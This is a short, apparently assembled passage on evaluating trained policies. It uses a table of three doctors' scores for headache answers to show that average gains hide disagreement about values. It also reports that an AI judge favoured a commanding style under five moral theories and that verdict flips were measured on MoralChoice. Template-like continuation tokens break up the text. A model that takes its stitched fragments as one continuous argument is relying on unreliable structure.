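Adding annotators doesn't resolve disagreements about values. Suppose three doctors score the headache answers. Two want every warning sign listed. The third thinks long lists frighten people and hide the one instruction that matters.

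| Scored by | Untrained | Trained | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Doctor 2 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Doctor 3 | 0.60 | 0.45 | −0.15 |

The average gain is 0.10, and a majority vote would also favour the trained policy, but neither result shows that the policy fits some doctors' standards better than others'. Reporting the gain for each doctor does show this, and it lets the developer say whose standard the policy was meant to learn. The checks in the earlier sections can then test whether the policy learned that standard.

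In the experiment, the judge rewarded much the same commanding style under all five moral theories, so rewarding the quality of arguments may not avoid the problem, even though a judge of arguments needn't decide which theory is right. Verdict flips halved on MoralChoice's ambiguous scenarios, where neither option is clearly right. A verdict that changes with the order of the options is arbitrary, but if thoughtful people are evenly split on a scenario, always choosing one action is no more correct than always choosing the other.
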